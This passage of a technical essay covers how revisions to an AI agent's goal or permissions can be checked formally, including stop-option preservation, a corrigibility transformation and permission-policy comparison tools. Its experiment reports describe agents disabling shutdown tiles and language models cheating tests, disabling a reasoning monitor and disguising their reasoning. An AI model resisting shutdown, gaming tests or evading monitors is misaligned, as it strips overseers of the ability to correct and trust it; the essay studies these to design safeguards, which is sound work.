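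It is also doubtful whether the old goal ever kept the budget secret. It left the choice of supplier to the assistant, so an assistant that always used Alder for high budgets would have complied. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* describes a related danger in systems with several users, in which someone with access to a secret can act as a "mole" and use the system's free choices as a code. Secrecy was a property of S as a whole and did not guarantee that any particular assistant would keep the budget secret. The company has to decide whether the freedom in S means that nobody has chosen a supplier yet or that both suppliers must remain possible at every budget, because a set of permitted behaviours cannot express the difference.

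### Stricter refinement and hypercontracts

Morgan tracks what an observer does not know by adding a third variable, the shadow H, which holds all the values of h that the observer still considers possible. A refinement may enlarge the shadow but not shrink it. The program v :∈ T leaves H unchanged, while v := h reduces it to {h}, so the paradoxical step from the first program to the second is no longer a refinement. In the purchasing case, after an order from Alder, the representative still considers both high and low possible under the old goal but only high under the new one, so the revision is not a refinement.

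Morgan argues that this protection is compatible with the usual laws for rearranging programs only if developers assume a stronger observer, one who remembers every earlier value of v and sees which branch the program takes. Under this assumption, the program v := h; v := 0 leaks the secret even though it overwrites v immediately. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) extends Morgan's solution from sequential programs to infrastructures with several actors.

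Another approach is to specify which systems are acceptable instead of which behaviours. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* developed pop-refinement, in which a specification is a condition on whole programs. A new specification refines an old one if every program that meets the new one also meets the old one. Every refinement step then preserves any requirement on programs, including secrecy.

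*Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) does something similar for assume-guarantee contracts. An ordinary contract accepts every implementation whose behaviours lie within the saturated guarantee, so a contract that accepts S also accepts S'. A hypercontract instead consists of a set of acceptable environments and a set of acceptable implementations. Refinement works as it does for ordinary contracts. The paper's running example is a circuit whose output must not depend on a secret input while an unprivileged user has access to it.

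When the acceptable implementations are closed under subsets, one can describe them by listing only the largest ones. For the two suppliers the list would be:

M₁ = {(high, Alder), (low, Alder)}

M₂ = {(high, Birch), (low, Birch)}

An implementation is acceptable if it is a subset of M₁ or of M₂. A revision that always uses Alder is therefore acceptable, but S' is not, because it takes one behaviour from each set. Comparing two hypercontracts of this kind means checking that each largest implementation of the new one is a subset of some largest implementation of the old one.

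The lists can grow quickly. Composing two such sets with k and k' largest members gives a set with up to k × k' largest members, and a quotient can have up to k^k'. The lists also cannot express a requirement that the assistant keep both suppliers possible at every budget, because a subset could always drop one supplier. A general hypercontract can express this requirement, but may not have such a short description.

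### Keeping the stop option

Suppose the office manager can send the assistant the message *stop* while it is working on a request, and the assistant then places no order. A revised goal leaves this message out. The original goal already permitted every behaviour in which nobody sends *stop*, so the trace inclusion holds even though the manager can no longer send it.

A modal transition system is a diagram of states and steps with two kinds of step. A *may* step is one that an implementation is allowed to have, and a *must* step is one that it has to have. Every *must* step is also a *may* step. In the definition that Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, give, the new goal refines the old if

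may' ⊆ may and must ⊆ must'

A revision can therefore remove permissions and add obligations, but it cannot remove obligations. While the assistant is working on a request, the comparison looks like this:

| Step | Old goal | Lower the cap to €300 | Remove *stop* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for up to €300 | may | may | may |
| Order for €300 to €500 | may | absent | may |
| Decline | may | may | may |
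| *Stop* | must | must | absent |
| Result | | refines the old goal | does not refine the old goal |

A revision that removes *stop* satisfies the first inclusion but fails the second. The company can protect other options in the same way. If it marks an order as a *must* step whenever an approved supplier has a suitable offer, the revision that always declines also fails. Incer and colleagues describe a similar form of hypercontract, in which an implementation has to contain one set of behaviours and stay within another.

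Alternating simulation reaches the same verdict by asking who controls each step. *Request* and *stop* are inputs, which come from the environment, while *order* and *decline* are outputs, which the assistant chooses. A new state q' refines an old state q if two conditions hold:

1. Every output possible in q' is also possible in q.
2. Every input accepted in q is also accepted in q'.

After each of these steps, the state the new system reaches must in turn refine the state the old one reaches. The lower cap only removes outputs, so it passes. The revision without *stop* fails the second condition because the old goal accepted that input and the new one does not.

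The requirement on later states rules out a stop button that does nothing. Suppose the revised assistant accepts *stop* and then places the order anyway. Both conditions hold while it is working on the request. But after *stop* it can still output *order*, which the old goal does not allow in that state, so the first condition fails. Modal refinement also rules this out, because it covers the steps available after *stop*.

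A revision may add inputs, such as a *pause* message, and still pass the test. As with a weakened precondition, the old goal does not limit what the assistant does after receiving the new message, so someone has to review that behavior separately.

Both tests compare only the steps that are available, so a revision can pass them even if the assistant has a reason to keep people from using those steps. If the old goal let the assistant order at any hour, a revised assistant could place all its orders at three in the morning, when the manager is asleep. The *stop* input would still work, but she would never get to send it.

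### Goals that give no reason to resist updates

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, studies this incentive problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts to maximise a numerical reward. An agent rewarded for completing purchases loses reward when somebody stops it, so it has a reason to prevent that. Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of goal update and calls for goals that do not make agents resist updates sent through designated channels, such as the manager's *stop* message.

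A goal consists of a reward function R and a discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count. The agent's current goal is itself part of the state, so it can change. Let P give the probabilities of what happens after each action. Let P_C be the same except that, in some chosen set C of states, updates sent through designated channels have no effect and the agent keeps its goal. The goal is corrigible if, in every state s and for every choice of C,

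optimal actions in s under P = optimal actions in s under P_C

If the two sets differed, the possibility of an update would be influencing what the agent does. The definition therefore rules out taking a detour either to avoid an update or to provoke one.

Hudson's construction turns almost any goal into a corrigible one. It has three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. Each action now includes a choice to accept or refuse. Since refusing is free, the agent has no reason to pay for any other way of preventing an update.
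2. Work out what each action would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused updates. Give the agent this value as its reward whether it actually refuses or accepts.
3. Add a small bonus δ for accepting.

The new reward for a base action a in state s is therefore

Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts, or Q(s, a with refusal) if it refuses

where Q is the expected total reward under the original goal. The agent receives this reward as soon as it selects the action, and its new discount factor is zero, so it gains nothing from still having the same goal later. With some invented values for the purchasing assistant and δ = 2, the result is:

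| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Order directly, refuse *stop* | 10 | 10 |
| Disable *stop* first, then order, refuse *stop* | 9 | 9 |
| Disable *stop* first, then order, accept *stop* | 9 | 11 |
| Order directly, accept *stop* | 4 | 12 |

Under the original goal, the best action is to refuse, and an assistant that could not refuse would disable the message first. After the transformation, the best action is to order directly and accept being stopped.

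Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible if the original goal places no value on the agent's own goal staying the same. Until the first update signal arrives, the agent also performs as well on the original goal as an agent that still has that goal. This second result assumes that an action's effects on the environment don't depend on the agent's goal. The construction discourages interference with the update channel only when interfering has some downside for the agent, so the designers must make sure that disabling the channel always has one.

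In the first experiment, small neural networks learned to cross a grid to reach a target. On the way they had to pass two tiles that could shut them down, only one of which belonged to a designated channel. Each tile had a button that disabled it. Hudson trained each version 64 times. With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the maximum, since the tile sent its signal only 90% of the time. No other version, including agents with an extra reward for accepting shutdown, exceeded 10%.

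A second experiment rewarded agents for picking fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that avoids unripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted an update in 95% to 98% of trials, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for agents trained normally. Agents given a large reward for accepting did so nearly as often when fruit was plentiful (96%), but in only 74% of trials when it was scarce.

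The third experiment used three language models and 64 coding problems that a program could pass only by cheating the tests. Hudson instructed the models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it noticed. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average. When their instructions included the transformed goal, they did so in 1% of cases, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. But those instructions also explicitly prohibited disabling the monitor, so the drop may show only that the models followed an instruction. This makes it weaker evidence for the construction than the grid experiments, where agents learned from the transformed reward itself. The models still cheated in about 92% of cases, since a corrigible agent pursues its current goal until someone changes it.

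Accepting later updates and narrowing the present goal are separate requirements. A corrigible assistant would accept an increase in its price cap to €5,000 as readily as a cut to €300. Hudson's definition covers updates to any goal at any time, and he warns that whoever controls the channel could redirect an agent towards private interests. The company therefore needs to check that the goals people send through the channel are refinements, or review them in some other way.

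Narrowing can also make an agent less willing to accept updates. One version in the grid experiment had no option to refuse a designated shutdown. Removing that option only removes behaviours, so it is a refinement by trace inclusion. But with both tiles active, these agents disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs and never accepted a shutdown. The transformation instead adds the option to refuse and gives the agent a reason not to use it. If the old goal forbade refusing updates, a reviewer who counted every available action as permitted would reject the transformation, even though it made the agents accept shutdown.

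## Revisions that loosen or replace a goal

Suppose the company stops letting the assistant decline desk requests, so the assistant must order every requested desk from an approved supplier for at most €500. Then all the approved suppliers raise their prices to €560. No behaviour satisfies the goal, and no refinement can help, because a refinement only removes behaviours. The company has to permit something the goal forbids, such as a higher price, another supplier or a refusal.

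Loosening a goal reverses the inclusion, so S ⊆ S'. An assistant that complied with the old goal also complies with the new one, but the old goal's guarantees may no longer hold. When the company replaces a mistaken goal, for example by switching to a different list of suppliers, the inclusion may fail in both directions. The company can use formal methods to keep the loss of guarantees small and describe it exactly, but not to decide which guarantees it should give up.

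### Weakening a goal until the system meets it

*Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications* (Andrew, 2025) considers a drone that should be able to land in high or low wind. After losing one of its four rotors, it can land only in low wind. An ordinary verification tool would report that the property fails, without showing the operator what the damaged drone can still do.

Andrew's method takes three formulas made up of true-or-false variables:

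- A describes the system and its environment.
- P_D is the desired property.
- P_C is the critical property, the weakest one that the user will accept. P_D must imply P_C.

If A implies P_D, the goal needs no change. If A does not imply P_C, the method reports failure. Otherwise it looks for a property between P_D and P_C that A implies. In the drone's case, R₄ and R₃ mean that four or only three rotors work, W_H and W_L mean high and low wind, and L means that the drone can land:

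A = R₃ ∧ (R₄ ∧ (W_H ∨ W_L) → L) ∧ (R₃ ∧ W_L → L)

P_D = (W_H ∨ W_L) → L

The search then runs as follows:

1. A solver looks for a case that A allows and P_D forbids. It finds one in which three rotors work, the wind is high and the drone cannot land.
2. The method deletes the rotor variables, which appear in neither P_D nor P_C, so that the new goal does not mention the drone's internal state. This leaves ¬L ∧ W_H ∧ ¬W_L.
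3. It joins this case to P_D with "or". The result simplifies to W_L → L, meaning that the drone can land in low wind.
4. The solver finds no further case, so the search ends.

If P_D and P_C contain N variables between them, the search takes at most 2^N rounds. It adds only cases that the system described by A can produce. Any property stated in the same variables that the system meets must also permit these cases, so the search loosens the goal no more than necessary.

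Fitting the goal to the system makes sense when a rotor has failed, but it is risky for an agent. If A described an assistant that sometimes ignores its price cap, the method would loosen the cap to match. The critical property P_C limits this loosening because the weakened goal always implies it. The weakened goal therefore refines P_C, even though it does not refine the old goal. If the company makes "every supplier is approved" critical, the search may raise the price cap but cannot drop the approval requirement. In the drone example, Andrew sets P_C to "true", which rules nothing out.

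The method so far handles only propositional logic, which has no operators for the order of events. Andrew points out that strengthening a contract's assumption also weakens the specification, and may be more natural when the environment has changed. The revision that assumed a price list from today strengthened an assumption in this way.

### The smallest change to a specification automaton

*On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) looks for the achievable goal closest to the original, for goals about sequences of events. In one example, a robot must visit three areas in order and then return to its starting area while avoiding the first of the three. A fast robot needs wide margins around anything it must avoid, and these margins block its way back. The user needs to know why the plan failed and what the robot could do instead.

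Kim and colleagues write the task as a specification automaton, a diagram of states connected by transitions. Each transition has a condition, such as "in area 3 and not in area 2". A behaviour satisfies the task if it can follow the transitions forever and keep returning to a final state. They relax the task by deleting parts of the conditions. For example, deleting "not in area 2" from the conditions for the return leg allows the robot to cross that area.

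A condition is shorthand for a set of transitions, one for each situation that satisfies it. Deleting part of a condition therefore adds transitions, and the new automaton still accepts every behaviour the old one accepted. A relaxation must not connect two states that had no transition between them, or add an unrelated alternative to a condition. These limits keep the new task close to what the user asked for.

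The minimal revision deletes the fewest conditions needed to leave the robot at least one acceptable behaviour. Kim and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The problem resembles a search for the shortest route, except that each deleted condition counts only once, however often the route needs it deleted. Suppose two routes reach the same point after two deletions each. A shortest-route algorithm keeps only one of them. If the next stretch needs a deletion that only the discarded route had made, the remaining route needs a third deletion that the discarded one would have avoided.

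In one example, the polynomial-time heuristic deletes four conditions when three would be enough. It always finds a valid relaxation if one exists, and in most of the experiments it found the smallest one.

Counting deletions treats all requirements as equally important. Kim and Fainekos (2014), in *Revision of Specification Automata under Quantitative Preferences*, let the user give each condition a value. One version of their problem minimises the total value of the deleted conditions, and the other minimises the highest single value. Suppose the assistant can fulfil a request only if the company accepts one of these relaxations:

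| Requirements dropped, with their values | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Approved supplier (5) | 5 | 5 |
| Brand (3), colour (3), delivery this week (3) | 9 | 3 |

Minimising the total value of the dropped requirements means dropping the approved supplier, while minimising the highest value among them means dropping the other three requirements instead. Minimising the total is intractable in general, but minimising the highest value can be done exactly in polynomial time. Deleting the same condition a second time does not change the highest value, so an algorithm can safely keep only the best route to each point.

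The second version protects the most valued requirements, though it may give up many lesser ones to do so. Neither version makes any requirement binding. Values must be finite, so even the most important requirement can be dropped if there is no less damaging way to complete the task, as with a soft penalty in a reward function. A company that will never give up a particular rule needs something like Andrew's critical property.

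### Retrenchment and a higher price cap

Sometimes the company already knows what the new goal should be and wants an exact account of how it differs from the old one. Banach and Poppleton introduced retrenchment for this purpose in 1998. *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment* (Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, 2007) explains it with a collection of numbers that can grow without limit. A programmer implements the collection as a list that holds up to ten numbers and ignores new ones when full. After an eleventh number arrives, the collection has eleven members and the list has ten, so the refinement proof fails. But every real list has some limit, and an engineer may consider this one reasonable.

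Retrenchment loosens the step-by-step condition of forward simulation. Let u be a state under the old goal, v a state under the new one, and R the abstraction relation. Leaving out inputs and outputs, refinement requires

R(u, v) ∧ new(v, v') ⇒ ∃u'. old(u, u') ∧ R(u', v')

and retrenchment requires

R(u, v) ∧ P ∧ new(v, v') ⇒ ∃u'. old(u, u') ∧ (R(u', v') ∨ C)

P is the *within* relation, which limits the cases the comparison covers. C is the *concedes* relation, which describes how the results may differ when R no longer holds.

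Suppose the company raises the assistant's price cap from €500 to €800, and both goals again let it decline. Let u and v be the total spent so far, and let R be u = v. For C, the company writes that the order cost more than €500 but at most €800, and that the old goal would have declined it:

C: 500 < v' − v ≤ 800 ∧ u' = u

| New step | Matching old step | Refinement | Retrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
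| Decline | decline | holds | holds, through R |
| Order at €400 | order at €400 | holds | holds, through R |
| Order at €600 | decline | fails | holds, through C |

The refinement proof fails at the €600 order because no step under the old goal adds €600 to the total. The retrenchment proof succeeds, and whoever has to approve the higher cap can read in C exactly what it adds. The proof also checks that description. If someone had typed €8,000 instead of €800 as the new cap, a €900 order would satisfy neither R nor C, and the proof would fail.

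This works only if P and C are informative. If C is "true", any revision of this goal passes, since the old goal always has some step available. If P restricts the comparison to orders below €500, the proof does not cover orders of €500 or more.

Retrenchment also guarantees less about later steps. A refinement step always restores R, so the proof applies again to the following step. After the €600 order, the two totals differ and R is false, so the proof places no condition on the next order. To limit total spending, the company would need a different relation, perhaps one that counts the expensive orders.

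Banach and colleagues accept this loss. Refinement ensures that a user cannot tell that a new system has replaced the old one. Retrenchment openly describes the new system in terms of the old, so it can relate very different models. *Retrenchment* (1999) gives the example of a continuous model and a discrete one, both of which engineers need when software controls physical equipment.

### Narrowing a goal after an irreversible action

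A revision that refines the old goal can still fail if it arrives too late. Suppose the assistant has paid €400 for a desk and cannot get a refund. The company then lowers the cap from €500 to €300 and applies the new cap to the whole task. The new goal refines the old one, and an assistant that had not started could meet it, but this assistant has already spent more than €300.

Let h be what has happened so far. The ways of finishing the task that the new goal permits are

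S'ₕ = {t : h followed by t is in S'}

This set is empty because every behaviour that begins with h includes the €400 order, so the assistant cannot comply whatever it does next. The company therefore has to check feasibility from the current state as well as from the start.

Whether a revision comes too late depends on what the agent can undo. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's actions into four classes:

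- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the outside world unchanged.
- Reversible actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions, such as a settled payment, have no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one.

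If a compensable action conflicts with the revised goal, the agent has to remedy it. If the conflicting action is irreversible, no algorithm can fully satisfy the revised goal. Zhai and colleagues conclude that better planning cannot remove these consequences, but that designers can reduce them by adding ways to cancel an action or by postponing irreversible steps.

Their classes concern the state of the world, so they apply most directly to goals about final results. If the assistant could cancel the €400 order, it could satisfy "no order above €300 is outstanding at the end", but not "never place an order above €300". The second goal is a safety property, and the behaviour still includes placing the order even if the assistant later cancels it.

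Zhai and colleagues also sort revisions into three main types:

| Type | Example | Does the new goal refine the old? |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | also invite the marketing team | usually |
| Restrictive | the budget must not exceed 5,000 | yes |
| Substitutive | hold an outdoor barbecue instead of an indoor dinner | no |

"Goal Revision as Specification Refinement" describes an additive revision as extending the specification and a restrictive one as narrowing it. But it writes the updated specification as S₀ ∪ {φ}, where S₀ is the list of existing requirements and φ is the new one. Both types therefore add a requirement, so both normally narrow the goal. The invitation to marketing is an exception if the old goal forbade inviting anyone not already on the guest list. The barbecue revision has to remove the old clause, or the specification would require the event to be both indoors and outdoors.

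Their algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the revised goal. It keeps the work done before that action, undoes or compensates for what followed where possible, and makes a new plan. They tested it on simulated tasks, such as planning an event, with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5:

| Response to the revision | Additive | Restrictive | Substitutive |
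|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 3.19 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| Add it to the goal and carry on | 3.63 | 1.92 | 2.72 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.93 |
| Start again | 3.34 | 2.93 | 3.08 |
| Know the revision from the beginning | 3.94 | 3.33 | 3.68 |

Agents that carried on after a revision did worse when it was restrictive than when it was substitutive, even though only restrictive revisions refine the old goal. Zhai and colleagues explain that the agent's earlier actions had already broken the new budget limit. Returning to the earliest conflict wasted an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and overall quality was about the same.

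Zhai and colleagues designed each revision to contradict an action the agent had just taken, so the scores do not measure how often real revisions cause such conflicts. The result also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, returning to the earliest conflict scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the revision (2.08), while starting over scored 2.48.

### Computing a new strategy when a goal arrives

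Suppose the assistant has to order a desk and a chair, and after it orders the desk, the office manager also asks for a lamp. If the assistant planned from scratch for all three items, it would order a second desk. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by evaluating the old goal from the start of the task and the new goal from when it was added. LTLf is linear temporal logic for finite sequences, and synthesis means computing a strategy that achieves a goal whatever the environment does.

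Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Build an automaton for each goal that accepts exactly the finite behaviours that satisfy it.
2. Move the old goal's automaton to the state it reaches after the events so far. For the assistant, this is the state in which only the chair is missing.
3. Combine the two automata into one that keeps track of both goals.
4. Treat the result as a game against the environment, and work out from which states the agent can be sure of reaching an accepting state. If the present state is one of them, return a winning strategy. Otherwise, report that none exists.

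The combined goal permits a behaviour only if the whole behaviour satisfies the old goal and the part from now on satisfies the new one, so it refines the old goal. De Giacomo and colleagues prove the corresponding result for strategies, that an agent switching to the new strategy partway through still achieves the old goal.

The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is ordinary LTLf synthesis. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the size of the goals because the automata built in the first step can become that large. They rarely get that large in practice, and the algorithm can reuse the old goal's automaton when another goal arrives. In the experiments, an alternative that rewrote the old formula and rebuilt its automaton each time was much slower.

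If the company applied the €300 cap only from now on, the assistant that had already paid €400 could still comply. But if it must also buy a chair and the cheapest one costs €350, no strategy satisfies both goals, and step 4 reports this. Someone then has to decide whether to reject the new goal or drop an old one, which De Giacomo and colleagues leave to future work. The company could use the weakening methods to look for a compromise.

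### How well web agents follow revised goals

Present web agents do not compute strategies with this kind of guarantee. In DynaRev, the benchmark of changing web requests, Zhang and colleagues found that agents often met most of the requirements without completing the task:

| Model | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met | Suitable first response to a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
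| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% | 68.8% |

The last column shows how often an agent adjusted its behaviour appropriately just after a revision. Even when agents did so, they went on to satisfy only 59% to 72% of the requirements in that revision, depending on the model. In one case, an agent correctly worked out that a condition had made a cheaper option acceptable, but then chose a more expensive one.

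Refinements are not clearly easier to follow. All five models scored higher with additive revisions than with unconditional overrides on the shorter tasks, but lower on the longer ones. The revision types were tested on different tasks, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the revision.

In a paired test, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents 30 tasks twice, once with all the requirements at the start and once with some added along the way. Adding requirements later improved the score in 32% of the pairs, lowered it in 28% and made no difference in 40%. Many of the failures were therefore probably due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than the change of goal.

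How the agent receives a revision also affects its performance. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a subset of the tasks, combining the original request and its revisions into one updated instruction raised the average share of requirements met from 64.7% to 71.8%, and the agent needed fewer steps. Resetting the browser after each revision lowered the share to 58.6%, because the agent lost its progress and had to repeat work within a limit of 100 steps. The same model helped construct the tasks and judged all the results, including its own, so small differences between models should be interpreted with caution.

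## Automatic checks on revised permissions and subgoals

A company that revises its assistant's goal a few times a year can check each change by hand. But if an agent updates its own permissions or sets itself new subgoals during a task, a program needs to check each change before the agent continues. The program either finds a counterexample, meaning a behaviour that the new goal permits but the old one did not, or proves that none exists.

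### Searching two automata for a counterexample

Suppose the old goal requires a manager's approval for every expensive order, and the revised goal lets one approval cover any number of orders. Each goal is an automaton with two states, *waiting* and *approved*, and two events, *approve* and *order*. In both automata, *approve* leads to *approved*, the only state in which an order can happen. After an order, the old automaton returns to *waiting*, while the new one stays in *approved*.

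A program can run both automata on the same events and look for an event that only the new goal permits:

| Event | New goal's state | Old goal's state |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | waiting | waiting |
| approve | approved | approved |
| order | approved | waiting |
| order | approved | no such step |

The sequence *approve, order, order* is a counterexample, so the new goal does not refine the old one. If the two goals swap roles, the search visits the same three pairs of states and finds no event that only the old goal permits. The old goal therefore refines the new one, and the revision only loosens the goal. The search never needs to visit a pair twice, so it visits at most m × n pairs for automata with m and n states. If the goals also restrict how a behaviour may end, or what must happen again and again, the search must also compare those conditions.

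This method is fast when the old goal's automaton is deterministic, meaning that each sequence of events leads to at most one state. If it is nondeterministic, the program has to track the set of states the automaton could be in, and an automaton with n states has up to 2ⁿ such sets. For example, a rule might require the tenth event from the end of a session to be an approval. A nondeterministic automaton can check this with 11 states, because at each approval it can branch to a path that accepts if exactly nine more events follow. A deterministic automaton needs 1,024 states to record which of the last ten events were approvals.

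Deciding inclusion is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic automata, including those that describe infinite behaviours. The memory needed grows polynomially with the size of the automata, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking for a forward simulation between two finite automata takes polynomial time, and finding one proves inclusion. But inclusion can hold when no forward simulation exists, as it would for the assistant that waits an hour before deciding.

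### Asking a solver about rules

Automata are well suited to rules about the order of events. Permissions more often depend on data, such as a price or a user's name, and a program can't try every price and every name. It can instead use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which takes a formula about numbers, text and other data and tries either to find values that make it true or to prove that there are none. To compare two sets of rules, the program gives the solver this formula about a request x:

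new(x) ∧ ¬old(x)

For the price cap, the formula is

approved ∧ price ≤ 300 ∧ ¬(approved ∧ price ≤ 500)

No values satisfy the formula, because a price of at most 300 is also at most 500. If the company also drops the supplier requirement in the same edit, "approved" disappears from the first half of the formula, and the solver can return an unapproved order at €250.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers this comparison to its customers. They control who may do what with a permission policy, which is a set of rules about allowed actions. A check with the name CheckNoNewAccess takes an existing permission policy and an updated one. In AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the two versions are:

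| | Existing version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | start or stop a virtual machine | start or stop a virtual machine |
| Condition | the machine's owner tag matches the user's name | none |

The check returns FAIL because the updated version lets Alice stop a machine with Bob's name on its owner tag, which the existing version does not allow. Deleting a condition from a rule that allows something makes the rule broader, though someone who glanced at this edit might take it for a simplification because it only deletes text.

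In AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, PASS means that the update allows no new access, and FAIL means that it might. A company can therefore rely on a PASS and review the update more closely after a FAIL, as AWS recommended when it launched the check in 2023. However, each check covers only two documents, and AWS may combine several permission policies when it decides a real request.

A customer can also use the check to compare an update with a fixed upper limit instead of the previous version. In a longer example from AWS, the limit forbids handing certain sensitive roles to another service. The check fails only when an update goes beyond the limit, so a developer can freely add permissions within it. However, an update can also undo a restriction that someone added last week and still pass, as can happen whenever a revision is compared with the original goal instead of the current one.

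### What Cedar's comparison can prove

Cedar is a newer, open-source language for permission policies, and its designers left out features that would make comparing policies undecidable. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that presented the language, describes a sound and complete translation of Cedar rules into formulas for a solver. Soundness means that if the analysis finds no counterexample, none exists, and completeness means that any counterexample it finds is real. The designers wrote the translator in Lean, a programming language that also supports theorem proving, and used Lean to prove both properties. *SymCert* reports that developers later extended the translator to three new language features, which took four to eight days each.

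AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that can compare any two sets of Cedar rules. It reports whether the new set is equivalent to the old, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each set allows some requests the other does not. In the terms used for goals, the new rules refine the old if they are equivalent or less permissive. According to its documentation, Cedar's translator can verify several other properties, including whether two sets of rules allow no requests in common and whether a set allows everything or nothing. If a property fails, the tool can return a request that shows why.

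AWS illustrates the comparison with a photo-sharing application. The original rule lets people view photos they own, and also lets anyone view image files that are not private. A developer splits it into three shorter rules:

1. Allow owners to view their photos.
2. Allow anyone to view image files.
3. Forbid anyone to view private files.

The comparison shows that the new rules are less permissive. In Cedar, a rule that forbids a request overrides every rule that allows it, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. The developer fixes this by deleting the third rule and adding "unless the file is private" to the second. The tool then reports that the two versions are equivalent.

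A test for refinement alone would have approved the faulty version, because it allows nothing new. Cedar's tools can also help with this problem. As *AutoCedar* (2026) points out, many requirements can themselves be written as Cedar rules. A company could therefore write one set of rules for the most it will ever allow and another for the least its users need, and check that each revision lies between the two:

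minimum ⊆ new ⊆ maximum

If the minimum includes owners viewing their private photos, the faulty version fails the first inclusion. This inclusion keeps the minimum actions permitted, but cannot make an agent perform them.

### Permissions that change while an agent works

AWS's customers edit their permission policies between deployments, but *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to policies that change during a task. The system sits between a language-model agent and its tools. A policy P contains rules that allow or forbid calls to each tool, with conditions on the arguments. P allows a call if at least one allowing rule matches it and no forbidding rule does. A(P) is the set of calls that P allows.

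A language model writes the first version of P from the user's request. As the agent learns more, the model can propose an updated version P', and for each tool a solver tests whether every call that P' allows is also allowed by P. Together these tests decide whether

A(P') ⊆ A(P)

If the inclusion holds, the update is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it is an expansion and needs approval. A person can decide, or the company can set a rule in advance, such as denying every expansion.

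In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service, and the permission policy then changes twice. The table adds a third update for comparison:

| Proposed update | Calls it allows | Result |
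|---|---|---|
| Allow reading recent emails and sending Slack messages | everything from before and more | needs approval |
| Limit Slack messages to the user's own account | fewer than before | takes effect |
| Switch the permitted Slack recipient to a colleague | some removed, some added | needs approval |

The third update is incomparable with the version before it. The number of permitted recipients stays the same, but the agent may now send a message it could not send before. The informal overview in *Progent* counts an update as an expansion only if it allows a strictly larger set, so a check based on it would not detect this change. The formal definition and the algorithm do detect it because they use the inclusion above.

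Between approvals, each set of allowed calls is a subset of the one before, because refinement is transitive. This holds even if the language model makes a poor judgement, such as misreading an email or following instructions that a stranger put in it, because the solver will still classify any additional permission as an expansion. But the guarantee depends on the first version, which the same kind of model writes. If that version is too broad, later narrowings may leave the excess in place.

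On AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks that Xiao and colleagues also used, only 6% of updates needed approval. This suggests that asking a person each time would be practical, though a long task can involve many updates and so could still need several approvals. The other 94% may include updates that changed nothing, which Shi and colleagues count as narrowings. In most of their experiments, the system approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. Those results therefore measure how well a language model writes permissions, but not how much the inclusion test adds.

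A company can also give the system fixed rules that apply to every task. Shi and colleagues state that the combined rules never allow more than the fixed rules alone, but under their algorithm they can. If the fixed rules don't mention a call, the system blocks it when the task has no rules of its own. When the task does have rules, the system checks the call against those, and they may allow it. A call that the fixed rules explicitly forbid stays blocked. As with unlisted items under the refinement calculus, a company has to explicitly forbid whatever it wants ruled out.

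An update can pass verification without being a refinement. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich et al., 2026) describes another system in which a language model revises an agent's rules during use. Its verifier checks that the rules are well formed and that no two of them give opposite answers for the same action. It also replays past decisions that were correct and counts how many the revision would change. The system doesn't require that number to be zero, but weighs it against the mistakes the revision fixes. A new rule that allows an action no earlier rule mentioned can pass all these checks. They therefore don't guarantee that the agent's permissions only shrink, though that may be reasonable when the aim is to learn better rules from experience.

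### What a guarantee about single calls leaves out

A(P) contains individual calls, so Progent's test can't check whether a series of permitted calls is acceptable. If the assistant may place an order of up to €500, it may place ten of them. If it may both read the confidential budget and write to suppliers, A(P) doesn't rule out writing to suppliers after reading the budget.

Narrowing permissions can also do harm. Suppose an update removes the assistant's permission to message the office manager. The set of allowed calls shrinks, so the update takes effect without approval, and the assistant can no longer ask her about a doubtful order. To prevent this, the company would need a minimum like the one for the photo application.

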